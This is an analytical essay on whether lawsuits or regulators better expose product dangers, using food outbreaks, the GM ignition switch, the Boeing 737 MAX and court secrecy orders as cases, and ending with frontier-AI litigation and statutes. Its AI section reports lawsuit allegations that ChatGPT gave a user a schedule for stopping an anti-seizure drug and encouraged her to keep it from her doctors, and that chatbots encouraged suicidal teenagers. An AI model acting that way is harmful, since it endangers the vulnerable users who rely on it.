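The Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and peanut paste that other companies put into crackers, ice cream and hundreds of other products. A *Salmonella* outbreak from its plants in 2008 and 2009 led to more than 700 confirmed illnesses and nine deaths.

In 2008, months before officials traced a *Salmonella* outbreak to a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia, a private auditor rated the plant "superior". The plant's owner paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor had less than a day to inspect the plant, his expertise was in fresh produce, and his instructions didn't require him to test for *Salmonella*. Kellogg, which bought peanut paste from the plant, relied on such audits and lost tens of millions of dollars in the recall that followed.

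Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and both times decided not to buy from it. Nestlé and Kellogg could expect similar lawsuits and brand damage if they sold contaminated food, yet Nestlé inspected the plants itself and Kellogg accepted a certificate. The threat of liability gave both companies a reason to check suppliers, but it didn't ensure that the checks were adequate.

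Public inspection failed too. Georgia inspectors visited the Blakely plant on the FDA's behalf and found only minor faults. The most important evidence was in the company's own files, which contained repeated laboratory findings of *Salmonella*. The company had shipped some of the affected products anyway, and no law required it or the laboratory to tell anyone about the results. The FDA obtained them only after people had fallen ill.

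Lawsuits could do little to the company afterwards because it filed for bankruptcy within weeks of the first recalls. Its victims shared about $12 million of insurance money. The heaviest punishment came from criminal law, when a court sentenced the company's head, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison in 2015. Gremillion (2026), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, points out in *Tracing a Monumental Food Safety Failure* that the Department of Justice has since disbanded the branch that brought the case.

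This case is consistent with Lytton's account but makes it less reassuring. Several overlapping checks are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Kellogg's check was the auditor's visit, and he saw what the audited company chose to show him. An auditor might be more careful if victims could sue him too. *Liability of Private Outside Food Safety Auditors for Injuries to Consumers*, on Bill Marler's site, explains that courts tend to protect financial auditors from claims by outsiders, but are more willing to hold people liable when they undertake to ensure someone's safety.

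### Connecting a patient to a farm

To win a lawsuit, a victim has to connect her illness to a product and the product to a company. Genetic sequencing helps with the first step. A laboratory reads the DNA of the bacteria from a patient and adds it to a shared database. If patients in Ohio and Texas have nearly identical bacteria, investigators ask both what they ate. Before such databases existed, officials would often have treated the two patients as unrelated. If the same strain turns up in an unopened package or a factory drain, the victims have strong evidence against a particular product, though not complete proof, since one strain can get into several foods.

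The second step depends on business records. Under the FDA's food traceability rule, the company that first packs certain foods, such as leafy greens, must assign each batch a lot code. That code must appear in the records at each later stage, including delivery to the restaurant or shop. Companies would have to give the FDA these records within 24 hours of a request.

A lawsuit against the FDA helped bring about the rule. Congress told the agency to propose it by January 2013. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*, the FDA missed the deadline and the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued. A federal court then ordered the FDA to publish a proposal by September 2020, and the final rule followed in 2022.

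Companies still don't have to comply with the traceability rule. The original deadline was January 20, 2026, but the FDA proposed a 30-month delay and Congress then barred enforcement before July 20, 2028, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*. National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency also proposed not to enforce the rule against restaurants and shops that sell between $250,000 and $1 million of food a year. Those that sell less than $250,000 were already exempt.

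Congress has also told the FDA to look for more flexibility on lot codes. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, objects that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation, and that the rest is paperwork. He wants Congress to drop the instruction from the funding bill it must pass by December 11, 2026. Marler sues food companies for a living, so better records would benefit him as well as his clients.

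### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026, *Cyclospora* on iceberg lettuce caused one of the largest American food outbreaks of the century. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) gives a final count of 12,883 confirmed illnesses in 21 states, with 570 hospitalisations and two deaths. That is nearly as many illnesses as all reported food outbreaks caused in an average year between 2009 and 2015.

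The first known patients fell ill on June 14. Michigan health officials spoke to Yum! Brands, which owns Taco Bell, on July 2, and on July 6 they repeated a request for documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taco Bell knew of parasite outbreak weeks before nationwide lettuce warning* (2026). Federal agencies named the restaurants and the lettuce in mid-July. The supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, recalled the lettuce on July 17.

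Gremillion blames missing records for part of the delay. Taco Bell took nearly two weeks to hand over documents, and Taylor Farms took nearly a week to identify the farms. Taco Bell says it acted quickly and removed suspect ingredients from some restaurants before the recall. At the peak, more than 1,000 people became infected in a single day, so even a few days' delay could have led to many more infections. It is impossible to say how many illnesses the traceability rule would have prevented, because investigators also spent some of the lost time interviewing patients and establishing which ingredient to trace.

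The evidence against the lettuce is strong but indirect. Michigan analysed what 190 patients had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce. That alone is weak evidence, because many of the chain's dishes contain it. But delivery records from the restaurants also led to one supplier, even though other Taco Bells in the same states bought their lettuce elsewhere. Genetic tests also showed that the patients' parasites were related.

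These tests compare selected markers rather than the whole genome. KTVU's *CDC* reports that *Cyclospora* can't be matched through national databases as *Salmonella* and *E. coli* can, and that testing food for it is difficult. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) records that the agency announced a positive lettuce sample on July 18 and withdrew it the next day as a false positive. In October, Taylor Farms' *Information Regarding Cyclospora and Recall* (2026) still called the lettuce only "the potential source". A civil jury needs to find only that the lettuce was more likely than not the source, so the company may be held liable even without a positive sample.

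Customers filed proposed class actions in three states soon after officials named the lettuce, as Law360's *Taylor Farms, Taco Bell Sued Over Cyclospora Outbreak* reports. In August, a federal judge in Michigan paused one suit because of similar cases elsewhere, according to Law360's *Taco Bell Cyclospora Suit Frozen Amid Similar Cases*.

Even here, many patients will find it hard to claim. CDC's *Cyclospora Case Data* (2026) lists 20,996 confirmed cases nationwide between May and August. The CDC tied 12,883 illnesses to the lettuce, which leaves about 8,100, or nearly four in ten, with no official link to it. The share is approximate because the two counts closed on different dates. Slow diagnosis is another obstacle. *First Cyclospora Lawsuit of the 2026 Outbreak Filed in Illinois* (Marler, 2026) describes a Chicago librarian who went to an emergency room the day after the CDC issued a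 health advisory, but doctors didn't find the parasite until August 4.

Food lawsuits depend heavily on public agencies, even though tort supporters value lawsuits partly because they don't depend on a single agency. Victims' lawyers can use discovery to get a company's records, but they first need to know which company to sue, and discovery can't produce a lot code that nobody wrote down. Better public tracing would make lawsuits more effective, so regulation and liability can be complementary in food even in the economists' stricter sense. Cuts to public health departments therefore weaken liability as well as regulation.

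### Why outbreak counts can't measure deterrence

A fall in recorded outbreaks could mean that food has become safer or that officials are finding fewer of them. Sequencing raises the count by revealing outbreaks that officials would once have missed. In July 2025, the CDC made reporting of *Cyclospora* optional in FoodNet, one of its surveillance networks. Marler said in *California's Taylor Farms under federal investigation in nationwide cyclospora outbreak* (Fox 11 Los Angeles) that this change had weakened the response in 2026. *Colorado lawmakers urged to fill gaps in food system* (CBS Colorado) quotes FoodNet's reply that its active surveillance was never designed to detect outbreaks.

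The history of one company doesn't show whether lawsuits prevent outbreaks either. Officials traced a 2013 *Cyclospora* outbreak that sickened more than 600 people to salad from a Taylor Farms plant in Mexico. In 2024, they named the company's onions as the likely source of an *E. coli* outbreak at McDonald's in which one person died. Marler had sued Taylor Farms before 2026. The lawsuits evidently didn't prevent another outbreak, but the company sells a very large amount of produce, and nobody knows how many outbreaks it would have had without the lawsuits.

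It isn't clear what Taylor Farms should have done differently. In Marler Clark's *Nine-State Cyclospora Outbreak Tied to Taco Bell and Taylor Farms* (2026), a former FDA official said that investigators had never definitively established how *Cyclospora* got onto food in any outbreak, and that no rule requires farms to test for it. Chlorine washes don't kill the parasite, and heat would ruin the lettuce. Under strict liability, Taylor Farms may have to pay damages anyway, which gives it a reason to look for a better precaution, such as cleaner irrigation water. But a company that doesn't know how the parasite arrives can't tell which precaution to take, however much it expects to pay.

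Regular testing of food and irrigation water would measure safety better than outbreak counts, because it doesn't depend on anyone falling ill, seeing a doctor or calling a lawyer. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would also need to compare companies that face the same rules but different risks of being sued. They can rarely do this with food sold nationwide, for the same reason they can't with cars.

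## Case histories of what lawsuits revealed and concealed

Because there is so little statistical evidence, supporters of tort liability often argue from single cases in which a lawsuit exposed a danger the regulator had missed. The law professor Wendy Wagner drew a general argument from such cases in *When All Else Fails* (2006), which the *Georgetown Law Journal* published in 2007.

A manufacturer knows more about its product than anyone else. It has the test results, the complaints and the reasons for each design change, and it loses sales if damaging information comes out. An agency can demand these records, but it first has to suspect a problem, and its staff earn no more if their suspicions prove right. A plaintiff's lawyer usually works for a share of the damages and can question the company's engineers under oath. Wagner concludes that litigants are generally "more eager and more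 able" than agencies to find out what manufacturers know. She thinks a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make a product safer when the company hides the danger.

In Shavell's models, companies take care to avoid paying damages. In Wagner's account, the facts that lawsuits reveal also matter, because regulators can act on them and buyers can avoid the product. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom et al., 2024) reports that a growing number of tort scholars consider revealing such facts the main benefit of lawsuits.

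### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. According to Fortune (2014), the engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch even though it didn't meet GM's specifications.

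GM treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem. Automotive Fleet reports that NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, had data on the defect as early as 2003. The agency also received GM's 2005 service bulletin about the switch, according to *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?* (The Truth About Cars, 2014).

In 2006, two young women died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin, and a state trooper's report blamed the switch. GM gave NHTSA that report in June 2007. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) later found that two NHTSA employees had reviewed it without noting the possible link between the switch and the airbags. Also in 2007, a senior NHTSA official pointed to four deaths in GM cars whose airbags hadn't opened, but the agency decided not to investigate. In 2010, it again decided it had too little evidence, although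 its teams had by then examined three crashes, according to Just Auto.

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, NHTSA's staff didn't realise that the airbags had no power once the switch had slipped out of "run", so a stalled engine and a failed airbag looked like separate problems. Clerical failures made this worse, and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, lists some from the auditor's report. The employee who first screened complaints passed on only 27 about the cars that GM later recalled, or 3% of the total. Eleven of the 27 involved airbags that hadn't opened, but the next screeners saw no trend worth pursuing. GM also sent 12 reports about airbags in a newer Word format that NHTSA's statistical software couldn't read, and nobody analysed them until after the recall.

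Meanwhile, DeGiorgio had fixed the part in April 2006 by approving a switch with a stronger spring, but he kept the old part number, as Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes. Because the number hadn't changed, GM's investigators failed for years to work out what had happened. DeGiorgio denied making any change, first in 2009 and later under oath.

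In 2010, Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued, and their expert X-rayed ignition switches from older and newer cars and found that they differed. GM's outside lawyers called this a "bombshell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In February 2014, GM began a recall that grew to 2.6 million cars. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. The total rose to 124 deaths and 275 injuries after GM's compensation fund examined victims' claims.

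The lawsuit uncovered a part change that both the regulator and the company's own investigators had missed. The decisive step, comparing two small parts, required no legal power. NHTSA buys and tests car parts and could have made the same comparison if it had suspected the change. But its screeners had tens of thousands of complaints a year to sort, while the Meltons' lawyer had one death to explain and a good reason to pay an expert to explain it. Discovery made the finding more damaging because the engineer had denied the change under oath.

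IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015) reports that NHTSA admitted in 2015 that it had missed clues, but also said GM had hidden some of the information it needed. These claims can both be true, because the agency had the trooper's report in its files for nearly seven years before the recall but had no record there of the part change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

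The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every detail of a new airliner. Federal law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX under this arrangement.

The MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and gave it much more control over the tail. It relied on a single sensor. A senior Boeing pilot had asked the FAA's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When he learned that it now worked at low speed, he didn't tell the specialists. The FAA then approved a short computer course for pilots instead of training in a simulator. Boeing wanted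 that result because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and it didn't return to service in the United States until late 2020.

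Four kinds of inquiry followed.

| Who investigated | What they brought out |
|---|---|
| Indonesian accident investigators, 2019 | MCAS relied on one sensor, and pilots' manuals didn't describe it. Maintenance and crew errors also contributed. |
| The House transportation committee, 2019–20 | After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix, yet let it keep flying. In a Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who answered and who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. |
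| Federal prosecutors, 2021 | Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. |
| Civil plaintiffs | Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021. Shareholders who sued in Delaware used company records to show that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. |

The most damaging documents came from Congress and prosecutors, not from victims' lawsuits. Once Boeing accepted liability, the victims' trials were mostly about how much money each family should receive. Nader (2026), in *Ralph Nader Statement on Boeing Verdict*, complains that the judge in one trial excluded all evidence of criminal conduct. Nader is a longtime critic of Boeing, and his great-niece, Samya Stumo, died in the Ethiopian crash. Admitting liability gets families paid without a fight over blame, but it also means no jury hears how the company made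 its decisions.

Juries have decided three of the families' cases. They awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million to Stumo's family in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026). In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Boeing settled nearly all the other suits under confidentiality clauses. After the August verdict, only two suits over the Ethiopian crash remained, and the last suit over the Lion Air crash had ended in February, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*. In May 2026, a Seattle jury rejected a $250 million fraud claim against Boeing by the Polish airline LOT.

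The criminal case ended without a conviction. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed in 2021 to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. In 2024, they decided Boeing had not met them, and the two sides negotiated a guilty plea, which a judge rejected. In November 2025, the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, under a new agreement in which Boeing would pay $1.1 billion. In 2022, a jury had acquitted the pilot who dealt with the FAA.

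### Evidence that stays secret

In December 2011, with both sides' agreement, a Georgia court issued a protective order that forbade them to share what they learned in discovery, so the Meltons couldn't warn other drivers about what their lawyers had found. Engstrom and colleagues recount that Kevin Vincent, who was NHTSA's chief lawyer, later said the agency would have acted sooner with the evidence. The order may well have delayed the recall after 2011, but it can't explain why NHTSA declined to investigate in 2007 and 2010.

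Protective orders limit who can see the documents that the two sides exchange. A sealing order hides documents filed with the court, and a settlement can include a promise of silence that no judge reviews. All three can suit both sides. Suppose a company faces one claim worth $1 million, and publicity would bring 50 more like it. If the company pays the first victim $3 million for her silence, she gets $2 million more than her claim is worth, and the company saves $48 million. The other 50 victims never learn that they had a claim, and other customers keep using the product. In Shavell's terms, secrecy lowers the chance of being sued, so the company has less reason to take care.

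In the 1990s, the tread on some Firestone tyres peeled off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Victims sued throughout the decade, and Firestone settled many cases confidentially. Court orders also kept documents about the defect secret while accidents continued, according to Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*. The company recalled about 6.5 million tyres in August 2000, and the government eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres.

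The victims' lawyers share the responsibility. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that several of them, along with a safety consultant, had noticed the pattern by 1996 but didn't tell NHTSA for four years. They feared that the agency would investigate, find nothing and so weaken their cases. These lawyers were the eager investigators Wagner describes, but they had a financial reason to withhold what they found.

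Congress responded in 2000 by requiring manufacturers to report death and injury claims to NHTSA, so that settlements could no longer completely hide them from the agency. These early-warning reports included some of the data on GM's ignition switch that NHTSA failed to use. The requirement partly solved the secrecy problem, but the agency also needed people who could interpret the reports.

Evidence of how often courts allow secrecy was anecdotal until *Secrecy by Stipulation*, in which Engstrom and colleagues used machine learning to search the official logs of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. The two sides jointly asked for a protective order in 2.8% of cases. Among cases filed in 2012 in which the defendant had answered the complaint, the share was about 8.5%. Judges granted roughly 96% of joint requests, even with partial refusals counted as refusals.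 Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 requests, 392 never refused one.

The researchers read 300 of the orders to check whether the success rate was high because lawyers ask only when they have a good reason. The federal rule requires "good cause" for secrecy, but only 32% of the orders mentioned it, and only 17% gave a reason specific to the case. Judges left the lawyers' draft unchanged in at least 78% of the orders. They may have discussed some requests informally beforehand, and appeals courts in two regions let judges approve joint requests without checking for good cause. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with careful review. *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) examined 100 proposed joint orders from January 2018 and also found that courts regularly favoured secrecy too much.

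Sealing is supposed to be much harder to obtain because it closes the court's own records, but the 2026 study found that judges granted at least 90% of requests to seal. The other side neither opposed nor expressly supported about three-quarters of the requests, so judges often heard no argument against secrecy.

These figures show that courts rarely resist secrecy, but they don't show how often secrecy hides a danger. Many orders protect trade secrets or medical records. Restricting protective orders could also backfire, because companies might fight harder over every document. The Federal Judicial Center (2012), the federal courts' research agency, observes that parties are often more willing to hand over documents when they know these won't necessarily become public. A better rule might let the parties keep documents confidential but always let them give the safety regulator evidence of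 a danger. That would have helped NHTSA in the Melton case without opening GM's files to its competitors.

### Companies that would rather not know

Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from studying whether their products are harmful. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) examines this problem for chemicals and drugs. Suppose a manufacturer suspects that a solvent damages the kidneys, and a proper study would cost $2 million. If the study confirms the damage, hundreds of workers can use it to prove their claims. If the company then keeps selling the solvent, juries might add punitive damages because it knew of the harm. Without the study, each worker has to prove from scratch that the solvent caused his illness. Most will fail, so the company saves the cost of the study and most of the damages.

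Strict liability doesn't remove this incentive, because victims still have to prove what harmed them. A regulator can remove it by requiring the study before the solvent goes on sale. Once the results exist, lawsuits give the company a reason to act on them, so regulation makes tort more effective here.

Something similar happens inside companies that already know about a problem. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate its ignition switch. He reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, although he couldn't trace the instruction to a particular lawyer. GM had also trained staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. These habits may protect a company in court, but they also make it harder for engineers to learn what colleagues in other departments know. GM took years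 to recall the switch partly because its engineers didn't know what others at the company had done.

### How aviation protects its reports

Aviation addresses this problem by protecting some safety information from being used to punish people. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing 92 people, because its crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

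The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days usually avoids a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it from someone else.

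Accident investigations have a different protection. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone or write rules. A federal statute bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. The board relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to understand the wreckage, and they would be much less helpful if its conclusions could decide who pays. Plaintiffs may still use the facts its investigators collect, such as measurements and flight data, but not the board's opinion on the cause. Each side therefore has to hire its own experts, and the jury never hears what the board, the most independent investigator, concluded.

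Protected reporting trades some accountability for information, but injured passengers can still sue the airline. The protection is also incomplete. Airlines run their own voluntary reporting programmes, and after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal court refused to treat one airline's reports as privileged.

The system has collected more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people use it but not that it prevents accidents. It works best for honest mistakes, when the people who made them want others to learn from them. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American captain used it to complain that the MAX's flight manual was badly inadequate. The complaint was correct, but he couldn't report what Boeing had kept from the FAA because he didn't know it. Protection from blame does little to reveal a design fault that a company has reason to hide.

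### Whether regulators were captured

An agency may come to serve the industry it oversees, and supporters of tort liability think this is less of a risk with lawsuits. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) lists "distance from interest group politics" among the tort system's advantages as a source of safety information.

The GM case is weak evidence of regulatory capture. The auditors found untrained staff, bad statistics and unread files, which suggests that NHTSA failed through incompetence rather than deference to the industry. This matters because more money and training can fix incompetence but may do little about capture. The Meltons could sue without NHTSA's agreement, which was valuable whatever the reason for the agency's failure. They had an advantage over victims of food poisoning, who often need health officials to tell them which company to sue.

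The MAX gives the argument more support. Boeing paid the people who checked its work, and the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. But other parts of the federal government exposed most of this. Members of Congress and prosecutors also face lobbying, but after the crashes they had much less to gain from siding with Boeing. Capture seems to weaken once a disaster makes the news, which is too late to prevent the deaths it caused.

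A company can conceal what a lawsuit would reveal by paying each plaintiff for silence, without needing influence over the whole court system. If the judge hears only from the two parties and both want secrecy, the judge has little reason to refuse. This costs less than capturing an agency when there are few victims, but it gets harder as their number grows because one of them may refuse to settle.

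### Which cases become famous

Writers pick the GM case because a lawsuit mattered in it. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but few people would write a book about a routine one, or about a lawsuit in which discovery turned up nothing. Famous cases can show that discovery sometimes finds what regulators miss, but not how often. A review of studies and cases from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes product liability's overall safety record as mixed.

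Secrecy biases the sample the other way. In 2000, a Remington rifle killed nine-year-old Gus Barber in Montana after his mother released the safety catch. Twelve years earlier, the same model had wounded another Montana boy, and his family's lawsuit had produced evidence that Remington knew of the defect. A federal court kept that file sealed until 2012. If nobody had asked the judge to open it, the case would be missing from any list of dangers that lawsuits revealed or courts concealed.

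A fairer test would start with a random sample of recalls. For each one, researchers would find out who first identified the defect, when the regulator had enough information to act, and what plaintiffs' lawyers knew by then. They would need access to sealed files and confidential settlements, and would still miss defects that never led to a recall.

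## Frontier AI: current law, lawsuits and incidents

Frontier AI has no long record of recalls to study. Most lawsuits over it date from 2025 and 2026, and many have not moved past the complaint, which sets out allegations the plaintiffs have yet to prove. Judges will mostly apply ordinary state tort law, as in the brake hose case. The EU and several American states have also written rules specifically for AI, some of which could affect damages claims.

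### From a chatbot's advice to a damages claim

In January 2026, Wan Bowen, a Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about taking less of her anti-seizure drug because she worried that it was affecting her speech in job interviews. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026 for negligence and defective design, among other claims, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

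The parents first have to show that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care. That should be fairly easy, since OpenAI could foresee that users would ask about medicines. OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but this helps it more in arguing about what care was reasonable than in denying that it had a duty.

To prove a breach of that duty, her lawyers would look for a precaution OpenAI could have taken at a reasonable cost. For instance, the model could have refused to plan her withdrawal from a seizure drug, or told her to call a doctor when she described symptoms. The *New York Times* found that she expressed concern about the withdrawal at least 158 times. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. Courts usually won't let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of negligence, but they may admit evidence of it to show that it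 was feasible.

Causation is harder to prove. She had already been thinking of cutting the dose, so her parents must persuade a jury that she would probably have stayed on the drug, or come off it safely, without the chatbot's advice. The chat history gives them an advantage over most victims of food poisoning, who can't say what made them ill, because it records what the product told her and when. Her parents would still need discovery to learn what OpenAI's own tests had revealed about medical advice.

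### Whether a model is a product

If ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs can add product liability claims to negligence. American courts have traditionally used "product" to mean physical goods and have been reluctant to include information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. The court said the book was different from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

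A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case to address whether it counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. In May 2025, a federal trial judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

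The judge was deciding whether the claims could proceed, so she assumed that the facts Garcia alleged were true. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families. The terms weren't public. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's view of what a product is. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

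Her distinction is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The age check is plainly part of the design, but if a developer trains a model to agree with users and it then agrees with a dangerous plan, its words are also a result of the design. The label may matter less than it seems for claims about design or warnings, since many courts decide those claims under a test close to negligence anyway.

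A developer might also invoke section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. The protection fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the answers, although developers can argue that those answers draw on material from users and websites.

### Misuse by users and by third parties

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and has argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed *Raine v. OpenAI* among the lawsuits the company faces in late 2026, so the court has not yet ruled on that defence.

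Misuse isn't a complete defense if the company should have expected it. A carmaker has to consider that drivers will sometimes speed, and a chatbot company can expect that some of its users will be teenagers in distress. If both sides were at fault, most states let the jury reduce the damages instead of denying them, as the jury did when it divided responsibility for the Autopilot crash. If companies could avoid liability by prohibiting dangerous uses in their terms of service, they would have little duty of care left.

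Claims over a user's attack on someone else are harder. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. Another suit alleges that the chatbot worsened the mental illness of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

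These plaintiffs rely on two theories. The first theory is that the product helped or encouraged an attacker. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not where the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The second theory is that the company knew of a danger and told nobody. American tort law rarely requires anyone to warn of a stranger's crime, but the Supreme Court of California made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976) for a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person. The courts would have to decide whether a company that reads or scans millions of conversations is comparable to a therapist.

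Plaintiffs are filing more suits of this kind. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims range from product liability and negligence to invasion of privacy, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The number of complaints shows that victims can find lawyers, but it is weak evidence of how many have good claims, since filing a complaint requires no proof.

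State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026. It brought ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. These states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). An attorney general who alleges deceptive marketing usually doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person. Such suits can therefore put pressure on a company even when few victims sue, but they may bring the victims no money.

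### What the safety statutes add to a claim

Most of the new statutes tell developers to manage risks or publish information, and leave enforcement to officials.

| Law | Takes effect | Claim for accident victims | Effect on defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None | None |
| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | None | Removes the defence that the AI acted on its own |
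| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027 | None | Makes an audit relevant but not conclusive |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive, as revised | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, for individuals | Keeps a few narrow defences |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bans materially false statements about those risks or about whether a company follows its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk, but people injured in an accident can't sue under the act.

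They could still use it as evidence. If a developer ignores its published framework, a jury could use that framework as the standard of care. Negligence per se is less promising for most victims. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A court might rule against the family of one dead user on the ground that the legislature had a different kind of harm in mind, as the English court did with the owner of the drowned sheep. The act also gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep the promises in these frameworks vague, because each developer writes its own.

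New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state can enforce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It provides for fines but leaves compensation to other laws, and complying with it is no defence to a damages claim.

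California's AB 316 restricts only what a defendant may argue. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else, so the law does not make developers strictly liable.

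### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

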